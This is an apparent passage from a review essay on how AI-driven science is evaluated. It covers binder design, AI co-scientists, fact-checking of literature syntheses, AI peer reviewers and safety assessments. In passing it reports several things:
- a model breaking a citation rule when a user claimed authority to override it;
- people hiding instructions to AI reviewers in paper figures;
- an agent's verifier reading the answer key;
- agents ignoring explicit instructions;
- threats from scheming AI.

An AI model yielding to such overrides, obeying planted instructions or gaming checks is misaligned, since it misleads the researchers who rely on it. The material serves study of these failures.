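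The comparison of the best designs is more convincing. Twist or Adaptyv can measure how tightly a protein binds by finding the concentration of the target at which half of the binding sites are occupied. A lower concentration means tighter binding. The agents' best RBX1 binder reached half occupancy at 3.9 nanomolar, compared with 45 for the competition's winner. The winner was remade and measured on the same plate, which rules out many differences between experiments as the cause. Picking the best of 28 measurements favours a lucky one, so the comparison was still slightly tilted towards the agents, but luck is unlikely to explain a more than elevenfold difference.

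Even if the agents added little to the hit rate, they may have saved experts a lot of work. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, argues that the main advance was letting non-specialists run complicated design software through ordinary language. A hit rate doesn't measure how much skill or labour the design work required, so testing this claim would take an experiment in which non-specialists try to design binders with and without an agent's help.

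### Choosing which designs to test

In September 2026 Anthropic and Adaptyv started a public competition with five protein-design challenges, each lasting about a week. According to Adaptyv's rules, the sponsors would spend over $1 million testing more than 5,000 designs, or roughly $200 per design. Anyone could enter, but not every design would be tested.

The sponsors used a Claude-based system to choose which designs to test, and said that the system would not rely on any single computer prediction. They also promised to test up to 15 designs per challenge from each of about 30 experienced teams, while everyone else had to compete for the remaining tests. If the experienced teams used their full allowance, they would receive about 2,250 of the first 5,000 tests, or 45%.

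The hit rate will describe only the designs tested, not all those submitted. Many entrants also used Claude to create their designs, since teams that received free access had to use it. If Claude tends to undervalue a certain kind of protein, it may leave that kind out both when designing and when selecting, and the results will not show the mistake.

Testing a random sample of the rejected designs would help estimate the selection system's recall (the share of all binders that it selects), which can't be calculated from the selected designs alone. Suppose that 20% of 5,000 selected designs bind, or 1,000 designs. If 5% of a random sample from the 10,000 rejected designs also bind, the system missed about 500 binders, and its recall is about 67%.

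The sponsors promised to publish the selection method after the competition. According to Yue Shen, an entrant whose account Torres (2026) summarises in *No. 036*, the organisers released the instructions given to the AI but no documentation of the software that runs it. To check how the system chose a particular design, outsiders would need both. The sponsors have also promised to publish negative results, which many laboratories never do, and plan to release the data on 15 December 2026.

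### Google's AI co-scientist

AI systems can also propose explanations and treatments for people to test. In February 2025 Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that suggest hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. The ranking reflects only the AI's own judgement, so Google worked with outside scientists who had laboratory evidence or could produce it.

One of them, Gary Peltz of Stanford University, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. The AI co-scientist suggested three kinds of drug that affect how genes are switched on and off. Peltz's team tested them on small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory, and two of the three reduced fibrosis. Two drugs that Peltz had chosen himself did not work.

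A comparison with an expert's choices is more informative than a success on its own, but five drugs are too few to show that the AI is better. If two of the five drugs were certain to work, the AI's three would include both by chance 30% of the time. Steven O'Reilly, a scientist at the biotechnology company Alcyomics, also told *New Scientist* that the drugs were already well known to reduce fibrosis. The experiment could still be useful evidence about treating human liver tissue, but it is weaker evidence that the AI can come up with new ideas. Peltz's team published the work in a scientific journal later in 2025.

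Another test compared the AI co-scientist's answer with an unpublished finding. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had found that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by using the tails of different viruses to get into new hosts. When the researchers asked the AI co-scientist how these pieces spread, its top suggestion matched their finding.

The AI could not simply have copied the finding, because it was unpublished. But the researchers had given the system a paper they published in 2023, which described how the pieces of DNA take virus tails. That was an important clue, and the remaining step was smaller than early news coverage suggested. The laboratory evidence, which also appeared in a journal in 2025, supports the biological explanation. However, one question with a known answer is not enough to estimate how often the AI's top suggestion would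 be right on other questions.

### FutureHouse's Robin

In May 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organisation, introduced Robin, a system that proposes experiments and analyses their results. People carry out the laboratory work.

FutureHouse used Robin to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and proposed drugs that might do this. The researchers tested the drugs on cultured cells and compared the results with those from untreated cells. One drug looked promising, so Robin proposed an experiment to find out which genes it affected, and then proposed a second set of drugs. Ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, did best.

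FutureHouse said that nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease before. But other researchers had already studied drugs of the same type in connection with macular degeneration, so the new idea was fairly narrow. Specialists who know the literature should judge whether it differs enough from earlier proposals to count as a discovery.

The experiment supports the claim that ripasudil helps cultured cells clear debris, but it is much weaker evidence that the drug would preserve anyone's sight. Glaucoma patients already take ripasudil as eye drops, which provides some information about its safety, but too little of the drug might reach the back of the eye this way. Even if enough did, clearing debris might not slow the disease. Researchers could study how much of the drug reaches the back of the eye in animals, but they would need a clinical trial to find out whether patients keep more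 of their sight.

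## Literature reviews and reports that combine many sources

Whether ripasudil was a new idea for treating macular degeneration depended on what researchers had already published. A literature review answers such questions by collecting earlier studies and drawing conclusions from them as a whole. AI systems now write these reviews on request, often as long "deep research" reports based on dozens of papers and web pages. A reader can check a report without a laboratory, but checking it takes a long time. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found in *DeepFact* that a report can contain hundreds of claims and that a single difficult claim can take hours to verify.

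### Four checks on a synthesis

A text that combines sources needs four checks, listed here from easiest to hardest:

1. **Existence.** The cited source is real, and the report gives the right title, authors and date.
2. **Support.** The source says what the report claims it says.
3. **Inference.** A conclusion drawn from several sources follows from them.
4. **Completeness.** The report has not left out anything that would change the conclusion.

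A literature review might contain a sentence like this invented one: "Daily walking lowers blood pressure (Study A), lower blood pressure prevents strokes (Study B), and strokes often lead to dementia (Study C), so daily walking protects older people from dementia."

If all three studies exist and the sentence reports their findings accurately, it passes the checks for existence and support. But Study A measured a 3-point fall in blood pressure in healthy 40-year-olds, while Study B tested drugs that lowered it by 12 points in high-risk patients. None of the studies measured whether people who walk more are less likely to develop dementia. The conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from these sources. Someone who checked each citation separately would miss the mistake, because it is in the inference introduced by "so".

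The sentence could also leave out important evidence. If a large trial had assigned older people to walk every day and found no effect on dementia, the report should have mentioned it, but a reader would not find that trial by checking the three citations.

### Refusing references that cannot be found

Language models sometimes invent references that look real. *MuninAI* (2026) cites an audit that estimated about 146,000 invented citations in preprints and journal articles from 2025. Peer reviewers often miss them. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites research which found that roughly one in twenty papers at two leading computer science conferences in 2025 had at least two references that were probably fabricated. An automated lookup caught these references for a few cents per paper.

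Some tools look up each reference before it can enter the text. *No. 034* (Torres, 2026) describes PaperRaven, which Aaron Clauset released in November 2026 for building bibliographies on a chosen topic. A language model proposes papers, and ordinary code then looks up each paper's DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, in the bibliographic databases OpenAlex and Crossref. The code rejects any paper it cannot confirm. PaperRaven also logs why each paper was included or excluded.

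Enforcing this rule in code matters because a model may disobey an instruction. In tests reported in *Paper Pilot* (2026), telling a model to cite only the sources it had received eliminated fabricated citations, and the model left placeholders where no source was available. But the weaker of the models tested eventually broke this instruction when a user kept claiming the authority to override it.

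A lookup of this kind checks only whether a reference exists, and a rejection is weaker evidence than an acceptance. *MuninAI* mentions a study of 931 papers in which DOIs were the least accurate part of AI-written references, so a rejected reference may be a real paper with a wrong DOI. A paper may also be missing from one database but present in another, and the checkers in *HALLMARK* (2026) use five databases. *PaperClaw* (2026) labels each reference as verified, mismatched, not found or unknown, which handles the ambiguity better than a simple yes or no.

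*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) illustrates both limits. It reports that a lookup tool run on 26 of its own references gave 19 warnings, all about harmless differences, such as a preprint that had since appeared in a journal. It also states that the lookup does not establish that every source supports the claims near it.

### Comparing a claim with its source

Checking whether a source supports a claim requires the source's text, which is often behind a paywall. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool that finds sentences with citations, looks up the references, downloads any free full text and searches it for the relevant passage. The tool found free versions of 57.6% of references. It located the evidence in 98% of cases when searching only an abstract, but in 68% when searching a full paper. If both rates applied to the same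 references, the tool would find the right passage in a full paper for only about 39% of them. When the tool finds no support for a claim, the reason is therefore often that the search failed.

A source can also support only part of a sentence. The citation checker in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) has five verdicts: supported, weakly supported, partially supported, contradicted and unrelated. Its instructions limit it to the attached paper, which reduces the risk that the AI model will answer from its training instead of the paper's text.

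A claim can be false even when the cited source fully supports it. One report that Huang and colleagues examined said that some researchers had proposed training special models to judge long texts. The cited paper made the same claim and credited the idea to an earlier study, but that study had used existing language models as judges and had not trained any for the purpose. An AI checker accepted the claim because it matched the cited paper, while a human expert checked the earlier study and rejected the claim.

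### How accurate Kosmos was on each type of statement

An evaluation of one system suggests that inference is much less reliable than the steps before it. Kosmos, which the company Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025, takes a dataset and a research goal, runs for up to 12 hours, reads about 1,500 papers and writes reports in which every statement links to code or a paper. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three of these reports and asked independent expert scientists to judge them. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages:

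| Type of statement | How the experts judged it | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Tried to reproduce the finding from the same data | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Literature | Searched for support in published research | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Synthesis | Decided whether the interpretation was reasonable in context | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |

The overall accuracy of 79.4% does not show this difference. One of the failed syntheses concerned brain fats in mice whose bodies had cooled. One group of fats made up 31.0% of the total in these mice and 30.0% in similar mice kept warm, which Kosmos interpreted as a sign of an adaptation that could protect the brain. The expert pointed out that untreated mice fell in between, at 30.6%, and doubted that such a small change would have any effect. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos does badly on synthesis because it tends to confuse statistically significant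 results with scientifically valuable ones.

With only nineteen statements, the true accuracy for synthesis could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. But if Kosmos were equally accurate on every type of statement, and the statements were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The difference is therefore probably real, at least for this system.

The figure of 57.9% may even be too high, because the experts had to assume that the findings behind each interpretation were correct. If a synthesis relies on two findings, each with an 84% chance of being accurate (the average for the other two types), the chance that both findings are accurate and the interpretation is reasonable is only about 41%. Links to code and papers help a reader check the findings, but there is no link for the reasoning that joins them.

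Kosmos ran on models that are now old, so current systems probably do better on all three types. But the pattern seems to have persisted. In their 2026 survey, Kong and colleagues still found AI strong on tasks grounded in retrieved sources and fragile on tasks that required scientific judgement.

### Experts who missed the errors

Mitchener and colleagues treated the experts' verdicts as correct. *DeepFact*, a paper from Amazon, Duke University and Boston University, tested whether that assumption is safe. The researchers wanted to build an AI checker for deep research reports and needed ground truth to measure it against.

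In one study, PhD students who had published in their fields each wrote six research questions. Several AI systems from 2025 produced reports on these questions, and each student chose the three reports they felt most able to verify. A quarter of the claims the students received were hidden tests with known answers. Of the 143 hidden claims in the final test set, 23 were sound and 120 contained planted errors. One planted error swapped the findings of two papers, and another changed "one in 1,000" bacterial cells to "one in 300".

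Without AI help, the students judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, even though they knew there were hidden tests they had to pass to get full pay. They would have scored 84% by marking every hidden claim as unsupported, so they must have missed between 28% and 47% of the planted errors.

If these judgements had become the answer key, an AI checker that found a real error would often have lost marks for it. Huang and colleagues therefore let the answers change, in a procedure they call audit-then-score:

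1. An AI checker judges every claim.
2. Where it disagrees with the current answer, it must supply evidence and an explanation.
3. An expert compares this explanation with the one behind the current answer, and changes the answer if the new case is stronger.
4. The checker receives its score only after these revisions.

After three rounds with increasingly strong checkers, the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* attributes the improvement to the change in task. Someone starting from scratch has to find and interpret the evidence, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two concrete cases.

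The experts usually accepted the AI checker's judgment when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. In the first round, they misjudged 40 hidden claims that the checker had judged correctly, and they went on to correct 32 of them. On another 23 claims, they were right and the checker was wrong, and they switched to the wrong answer on only 4. But both were wrong about 16 claims, and the experts corrected none of those. An audit that begins with a disagreement cannot find an error that everyone shares, which is a good reason to use checkers built on different AI models.

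The team's checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches the wider literature and asks follow-up questions about the papers it finds. It agreed with the final answer key on 83.4% of claims when running on GPT-4.1 and 87.2% on GPT-5. Traditional fact-checkers match claims to short snippets of text, and the best of them agreed with the key on 58.5%. The comparison favours DeepFact-Eval somewhat, because two versions of it had proposed revisions to the key. Of the claims that the GPT-5 version accepted, 12% were unsupported. That share would probably be lower in ordinary use, since about four in ten claims in the test were unsupported, many because of planted errors.

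Cost also limits how much of a report anyone will check. The GPT-4.1 version cost $1.16 per claim, or about $350 for a report with 300 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut this to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy fell to 76.3%. Huang and colleagues gave their experts a sample weighted towards claims that were central to the report or likely to be wrong. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it means their finding that 27% of the claims without planted errors were unsupported overstates the error rate of a whole report.

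### What a review leaves out

Omissions are the hardest fault to measure, because to notice one a person must already know about the missing study or repeat the search.

Huang and colleagues re-examined the claim, taken from an older fact-checking benchmark, that drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The study behind the claim found no increase, but newer studies that followed patients for longer have reported a modest increase in the risk of cardiovascular disease. The studies measured somewhat different outcomes, so both findings may be right. A review that cited only the older study would still mislead a patient who expected to take the drugs for many years, even though every citation in it would pass the checks that the source exists and supports the claim.

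Benchmarks need a list of the papers a review should have included. *Constructing and evaluating automated literature review systems* uses the reference lists of 500 published reviews as the answer key and scores systems by R-precision. If a review cites 80 papers, the system selects the 80 it ranks as most relevant, and its score is the share of those that the review cites. If 48 match, the score is 60%.

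Scoring a system against the reference list of a published review takes little work because the list already exists, but it assumes that the list is complete. A system loses marks for finding an important paper that the list omits. Every paper also counts equally, so missing the one trial that would settle the question lowers the score no more than missing a paper cited in passing.

Other tests compare AI tools with the thorough searches specialists do for systematic reviews. According to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects studies of such tools, the research assistant Elicit has shown higher precision than these searches but missed more relevant papers. Its results also varied when people repeated the same search. These weaknesses may be acceptable for a quick introduction to a subject, but not for a review of a drug's side effects.

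Evaluators often ask an AI judge or an expert with a checklist to rate how well a deep research report as a whole covers its subject. A checklist can reveal a missing topic only if the person who wrote the checklist thought to include that topic.

When no answer key exists, two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many relevant papers both missed. Suppose one search finds 40 relevant papers and another finds 30, with 24 in common. The first search found 24 of the second's 30 papers, or 80%, which suggests that its 40 papers are about 80% of a total of 50. Together the searches found 46, so about four are probably missing. This estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same papers, as two AI systems using the same databases probably would. A librarian's search would be a better second search. A log like PaperRaven's also lets a reader look for papers the system wrongly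 excluded, though not for those the model never proposed.

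## Judgement by human and AI reviewers

Even with a complete list of earlier papers, someone has to decide whether a new one adds enough to them. A paper may also pass other mechanical checks (its code runs, its numbers match the logs and its references exist) even though the experiment doesn't answer the question or the answer interests nobody. Journals and conferences leave these judgements to reviewers. Some are now automated reviewers, AI systems that read research and report errors or give a verdict.

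A reviewer's judgement is hard to test because there is seldom an agreed answer to compare it with. Researchers therefore test narrower abilities, such as finding known errors, writing useful feedback, or giving the same paper the same score twice. An AI reviewer can be excellent at one of these and poor at another, which explains some of the conflicting claims about whether AI can replace peer review.

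### Finding planted errors

Researchers who plant an error in a paper know exactly what a reviewer should find. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half of them in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and were of four types:

- **Citations:** for example, reversing the conclusion of a cited paper.
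- **Numbers:** for example, percentages that add up to more than 100%.
- **Mathematics:** for example, a plus sign changed to a minus.
- **General issues:** anything from a typo to an abstract that contradicts the rest of the paper.

The choice of AI model made the most difference. When the team used a one-sentence prompt to ask for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. A detailed 978-line prompt helped the two weaker models considerably. The table shows the results with that longer prompt. It includes Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, and Skepthical, a reviewer the team built from several AI models. Each cell gives the percentage of errors found in astrophysics, then in machine learning.

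| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General issues | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37 / 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 |
| Claude Code (using Opus 4.7) | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |

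Citation errors in astrophysics were the hardest to find. Skepthical did best because it has to download and read the cited papers. Claude Code could have downloaded them but never did. Skepthical lost this advantage in machine learning, probably because the models' training had already covered much of the literature. An editor who wants an AI reviewer to check citations should therefore require it to read the cited papers, especially in fields that its training covered less well.

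Two small AI reviewers with publicly available weights found less than 3% of the errors in either field, even though one of them had been trained on about 79,000 conference reviews.

The team also had the systems review copies without planted errors. Skepthical raised 106 points about the 15 astrophysics papers. Only 2.8% were clearly false, but an editor would still have to consider about seven points per paper. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. Of those raised by the stronger systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

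AI models planted these errors and decided which reviews had found them. A person checked those decisions for only one paper. By design, the test does not cover novelty, importance or missing experiments. Like the planted errors in policy papers, these errors may be easier to spot than the ones researchers make.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93. Using several reviewers can therefore catch many more errors than using one, but it also means reading all of their false alarms, which Litvak did not count. In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. If someone deletes the sentence about how many participants dropped out of a study, everything left in the paper may be true, so a reviewer has to notice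 that something is missing.

### Comparing AI reviews with human ones

Another approach is to ask which of two reviews is better. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used 124 drafts from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help authors improve their papers before journal submission. The human reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the same drafts.

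GPT-5.5, an AI model from another company, compared each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). The AI review won nearly every comparison. The AI reviews kept their advantage when the researchers rewrote the human ones in the AI's style (Turner, 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*), which suggests that GPT-5.5 wasn't simply favoring AI writing. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

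Three former journal editors, who did not know that AI had written any of the reviews, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. If those judgements were independent, the true rate at which editors prefer the AI reviews could plausibly be from about 69% to 96%. This is good evidence that editors usually prefer the AI reviews, but much weaker evidence that they prefer them almost every time.

King and Worthington mention two other recent comparisons, which reached different conclusions:

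| Papers | AI reviewer | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 articles in *BMJ Open* | ChatGPT | Whether reports raised detailed and varied points | Human reports did better |
| 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini | Two editors' ratings on seven criteria | AI did better on five |
| 124 drafts at the Harvard service | Claude Opus 4.8 | Which review AI and former editors preferred | AI did better |

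These results can all be right, because a single AI review might be clearer, more accurate and more useful than a typical human review, while a group of human reviewers still raises a wider range of points. The studies also used different AI models and instructions, which might explain the different results. To separate these explanations, researchers could run the newest models on the *BMJ Open* articles and apply both measures to the reviews they produce.

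A preference for one review also doesn't show that the review found the most important flaw. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, points out that nearly all the Harvard papers were quantitative and that the former editors may not have been experts on the papers' subjects. An editor from another field can see that a review is thorough and polite, but may not realise that it missed the one objection a specialist would have raised.

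*CMU Paper Reviewer* describes a project that dealt with this problem by having expert scientists judge each criticism separately. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers, a much closer result than at Harvard. The two results don't contradict each other, because the project used an older model and compared it with the best of each paper's human reviewers.

The same project shows why precision alone is a poor way to choose a reviewer. Its own system made 4.7 criticisms per paper with a precision of 95.5%, while the Stanford Agentic Reviewer made 11.1 with a precision of 59.8%. Multiplying these figures gives about 4.5 good criticisms per paper from the first system and 6.6 from the second. An author with time to spare might prefer the longer list, while an editor with hundreds of submissions would probably prefer the shorter one.

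King and Worthington did not test whether authors' revisions improved their papers, or whether AI can decide what a journal should publish. Turner thinks an accountable person should make that decision, because it depends on what a field ought to read.

### Scoring the same paper again

Human reviewers are not very consistent when they decide what to publish. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and in 2021. As Kirgis and colleagues recount, the two committees reached different verdicts on about a quarter of the papers, which implies that a second round of reviewing would have turned down roughly half of those accepted.

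These two figures are consistent. According to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026), NeurIPS accepted about 25% of papers in 2021. If two committees each accept 25 of the same 100 papers and disagree on 25 of the 100, then each accepts 12 or 13 papers that the other rejects. Committees that chose at random would disagree on 37 or 38, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by much.

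AI reviewers can be more consistent than this, at least with themselves. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports on a University of Auckland study in which AI models reviewed 200 papers from ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, ten times each. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers, so the figure in the title is the share of papers whose scores did not drift. If all papers were equally easy to score consistently, each review would have about a 94% chance of giving the model's usual score. Depending on the model, between 91.5% and 100% of papers had scores that stayed within one point.

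A reviewer can be consistent without being accurate, for example by giving every paper a 6. Scores also vary far more between AI models than between repeated reviews by the same model. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compares six AI reviewers on the same 150 papers. The most generous averaged 8.43 and rated 99% of the papers "weak accept" or better, while the strictest averaged 3.95 and rated only 7% that highly. Two reviews of the same paper by the same language model differed by only 0.12 to 0.81 points on average. ICLR accepted 27.4% of submissions in 2026, and none of the six reviewers rated close to that share "weak accept" or better.

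Changing the prompt could also make a reviewer more or less generous. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), which compares versions of AI models as reviewers, includes a test in which the prompt states that ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions. Even a modest change in generosity can have a large effect on acceptances. Suppose an AI reviewer's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, and 10% of papers score high enough for acceptance. If a new prompt adds one point to every score, 39% will pass, even though the papers' ranking stays the same.

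A conference could avoid this problem by using only the ranking. *AiraXiv* (2026) reports that an AI scored a paper that human experts had accepted higher than one they had rejected about 78% of the time. Such a ranking could help an editor decide which papers to read first, but it is too unreliable for rejecting papers automatically. The 78% figure also measures agreement with human decisions, which are inconsistent.

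Human and AI reviews are also becoming less independent of each other. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* cites an estimate that people wrote at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews with AI assistance. If a human referee and an automated reviewer agree because both relied on similar models, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Developers already use AI reviewers' scores to advertise their research systems. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon et al., 2026) reports that its system's papers received an average score of 5.7 out of 10 from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, above the average for accepted papers at two leading conferences. But that reviewer found only 40.7% of the planted errors in the astrophysics papers, so a high score does not rule out serious mistakes. Authors may also try to manipulate the score. Torres mentions cases of people hiding instructions to AI reviewers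 in the figures of published papers.

### Reviewers that test their objections

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that developers should use AI to check claims instead of training it to predict human scores. Human reviewers have little time, so their scores partly reflect how impressive a paper looks. An AI that imitates those scores makes them less work to produce, but doesn't make it any easier to find out what is true.

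They support this argument with a simple model. Let *q* be the share of evaluation that rests on real verification, and let *r* be the variance of the errors in superficial judgements divided by the variance in the papers' true value. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is then

1 / √(1 + (1 − *q*)² *r*).

If *r* is 4, the correlation is 0.45 with no verification, 0.71 when *q* is one half, and 1 with complete verification. This formula applies when reviewers verify half of every paper. If they instead verify half of the papers fully and skim the rest, as You and colleagues first describe the model, (1 − *q*)² should be replaced by (1 − *q*), and the correlation at one half falls to 0.58. More verification raises the correlation in both cases. The model also predicts that authors will put more effort into appearances as verification becomes rarer, because appearances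 then determine more of the outcomes.

A large experiment with AI agents provides some evidence for checking claims directly. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a website for discussing preprints. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed one another's work. One laboratory's agents started a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews at about four cents each.

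The journal's referees usually read only the text, and its AI editor said that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". The referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but repeated the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions openly discussed the limitation. Only about half of these 21 objections were justified.

The results were better when agents looked beyond the text. While the refereeing was interrupted, the editor read the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious problem in each. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the studies' data. About half of the major criticisms (77 of 156) overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones.

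An AI referee's objection is therefore worth testing when the data are available, even if the referee called it minor. But an objection alone is not enough reason to reject a paper, since about half of the major objections did not change the conclusion.

### Rating rigour and novelty

The same project compared 202 of the agents' studies with similar human preprints from the same months. The raters did not know who had written each paper. On a 10-point scale, the agents' studies scored about 2 points higher for rigour and for how well their claims matched the evidence, and 1.27 points higher for the detail needed to reproduce the work. The human papers scored 0.39 points higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for significance.

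Hiding the authors' names prevents raters from using them to favour people or AI, but the raters here were two Gemini models that read only the text, so their scores measure how rigorous the papers appear. Maier also notes that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, where they followed a structured procedure for replicating results. Scores for studies from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from those for the human papers.

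AI ratings of novelty are especially doubtful. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI judges rated hypotheses written by people and by AI. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the AI hypotheses 53% higher for novelty, and DeepSeek-R1 rated them 18% higher. The researchers attribute this to a tendency of the judges and do not conclude that the AI ideas were more original. The two Gemini models in Ahmad and Schmidgall's project, however, favoured the human papers. Judging short hypotheses differs from judging full papers, but the contrast is a good reason not to use an AI's score to settle which work is more novel.

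It is more informative to ask what each paper contributes. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues did this for continual learning, which is about teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. They compared 125 of the agents' studies with 166 human papers from major conferences:

| Contribution | Human papers | Agents' studies |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or type of problem | 90% | 20% |
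| Proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing method | 76% | 11% |

Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves and offered no solution. The comparison favours people because conferences had selected the human papers, partly for originality, while the agents' studies had gone through no such selection. But selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If conferences accept a quarter of submissions, and 90% of accepted papers introduce something new, at least 22% of all submissions do. The rate among all human submissions would be as low as the agents' only if almost none of the rejected papers introduced anything new.

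New work can also be unimportant. This table would count a new benchmark that nobody uses as a contribution, but not a careful diagnosis of a widespread problem. Someone still has to judge whether a result would change what other researchers do.

### Review by people who know the question

The people best placed to judge an AI agent's research may be those who have spent months on the same question. Kirgis and colleagues therefore had the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers review agents' attempts at the same questions, a method they call shadow evaluation. The agents could not look up the answers, and the reviewers knew how difficult the questions were.

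The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers. Viet Nguyen gave one a strong reject. The other, on personas, scored 2 out of 6. Its reviewer rated originality 3 out of 4 but clarity only 1 out of 4, because it was hard to tell which parts of the paper mattered.

Both agents understood their question and proposed ideas similar to the original authors'. They then tested the ideas on small datasets they picked by hand or made up, and presented the negative results as important findings. Such results may only mean that the tests were too weak to detect anything.

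The agents also gave up too easily. They had six days, but dropped their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. Both left more than half of their model usage budget unspent. They ignored some explicit instructions as well, including limits on paper length.

The agents' AI reviewers had already raised many of the human experts' objections, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment. Caveats can make a paper more honest, but they don't answer its research question, so better reviewing alone would not have fixed these papers.

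Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at this kind of research, and newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same problems when they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, so the failures were not limited to one system. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach. A future study could at least reduce any bias against AI authors by asking other human researchers to work on the same question and not telling reviewers which papers people wrote.

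Expert reviews of this kind take days, but experts can apply their judgement to more work by writing down in advance what a good answer must include. Lee and colleagues did this for the follow-up projects that working scientists proposed. When the scientists later judged whether submissions had done what the scientists asked for, an AI grader using their written conditions agreed with all 41 of their judgements. Specific questions also made the AI more consistent. When two AI graders each assessed 52 submissions four times, one gave the same answer all four times to about 90% of the scientists' questions, and the other to about 95%.

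The conditions also covered nearly all the faults that the scientists found after reading the papers. But a paper could meet all of them and still contribute little. An unexpected discovery might also fail them because it answers a different question from the one the scientist asked.

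## Arguments that no experiment or proof can settle: philosophy, forecasts and safety assessments

It is harder to write down in advance what a good answer must include when nobody can find out whether an answer is right before having to act on it. No experiment can settle whether it is wrong to create a person who will have a hard life, or show today whether a forecast about 2040 is right. Before a company releases a powerful AI system, it needs a safety assessment, which is a reasoned estimate of how likely the system is to cause serious harm. At that point the system has not yet done anything in the outside world.

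Philosophy, forecasts and safety assessments are all conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, because people can evaluate them only by thinking and arguing. Much of the recent work on checking such arguments concerns safety assessments, since mistakes matter most there.

### How a safety assessment could mislead everyone

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research and each generation of agents helps to assess the next. They assume that the agents are not scheming, which means secretly pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that the plan could still fail, for these reasons:

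1. Before releasing the next system, developers need an estimate of the probability that it is not scheming. The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Producing it involves fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Reviewers tend to share the same biases, so consulting more of them may not help much.
3. Nobody can safely measure the property that matters, so researchers measure proxies instead, such as answers to honesty tests, and someone has to judge what the results imply about behaviour elsewhere.
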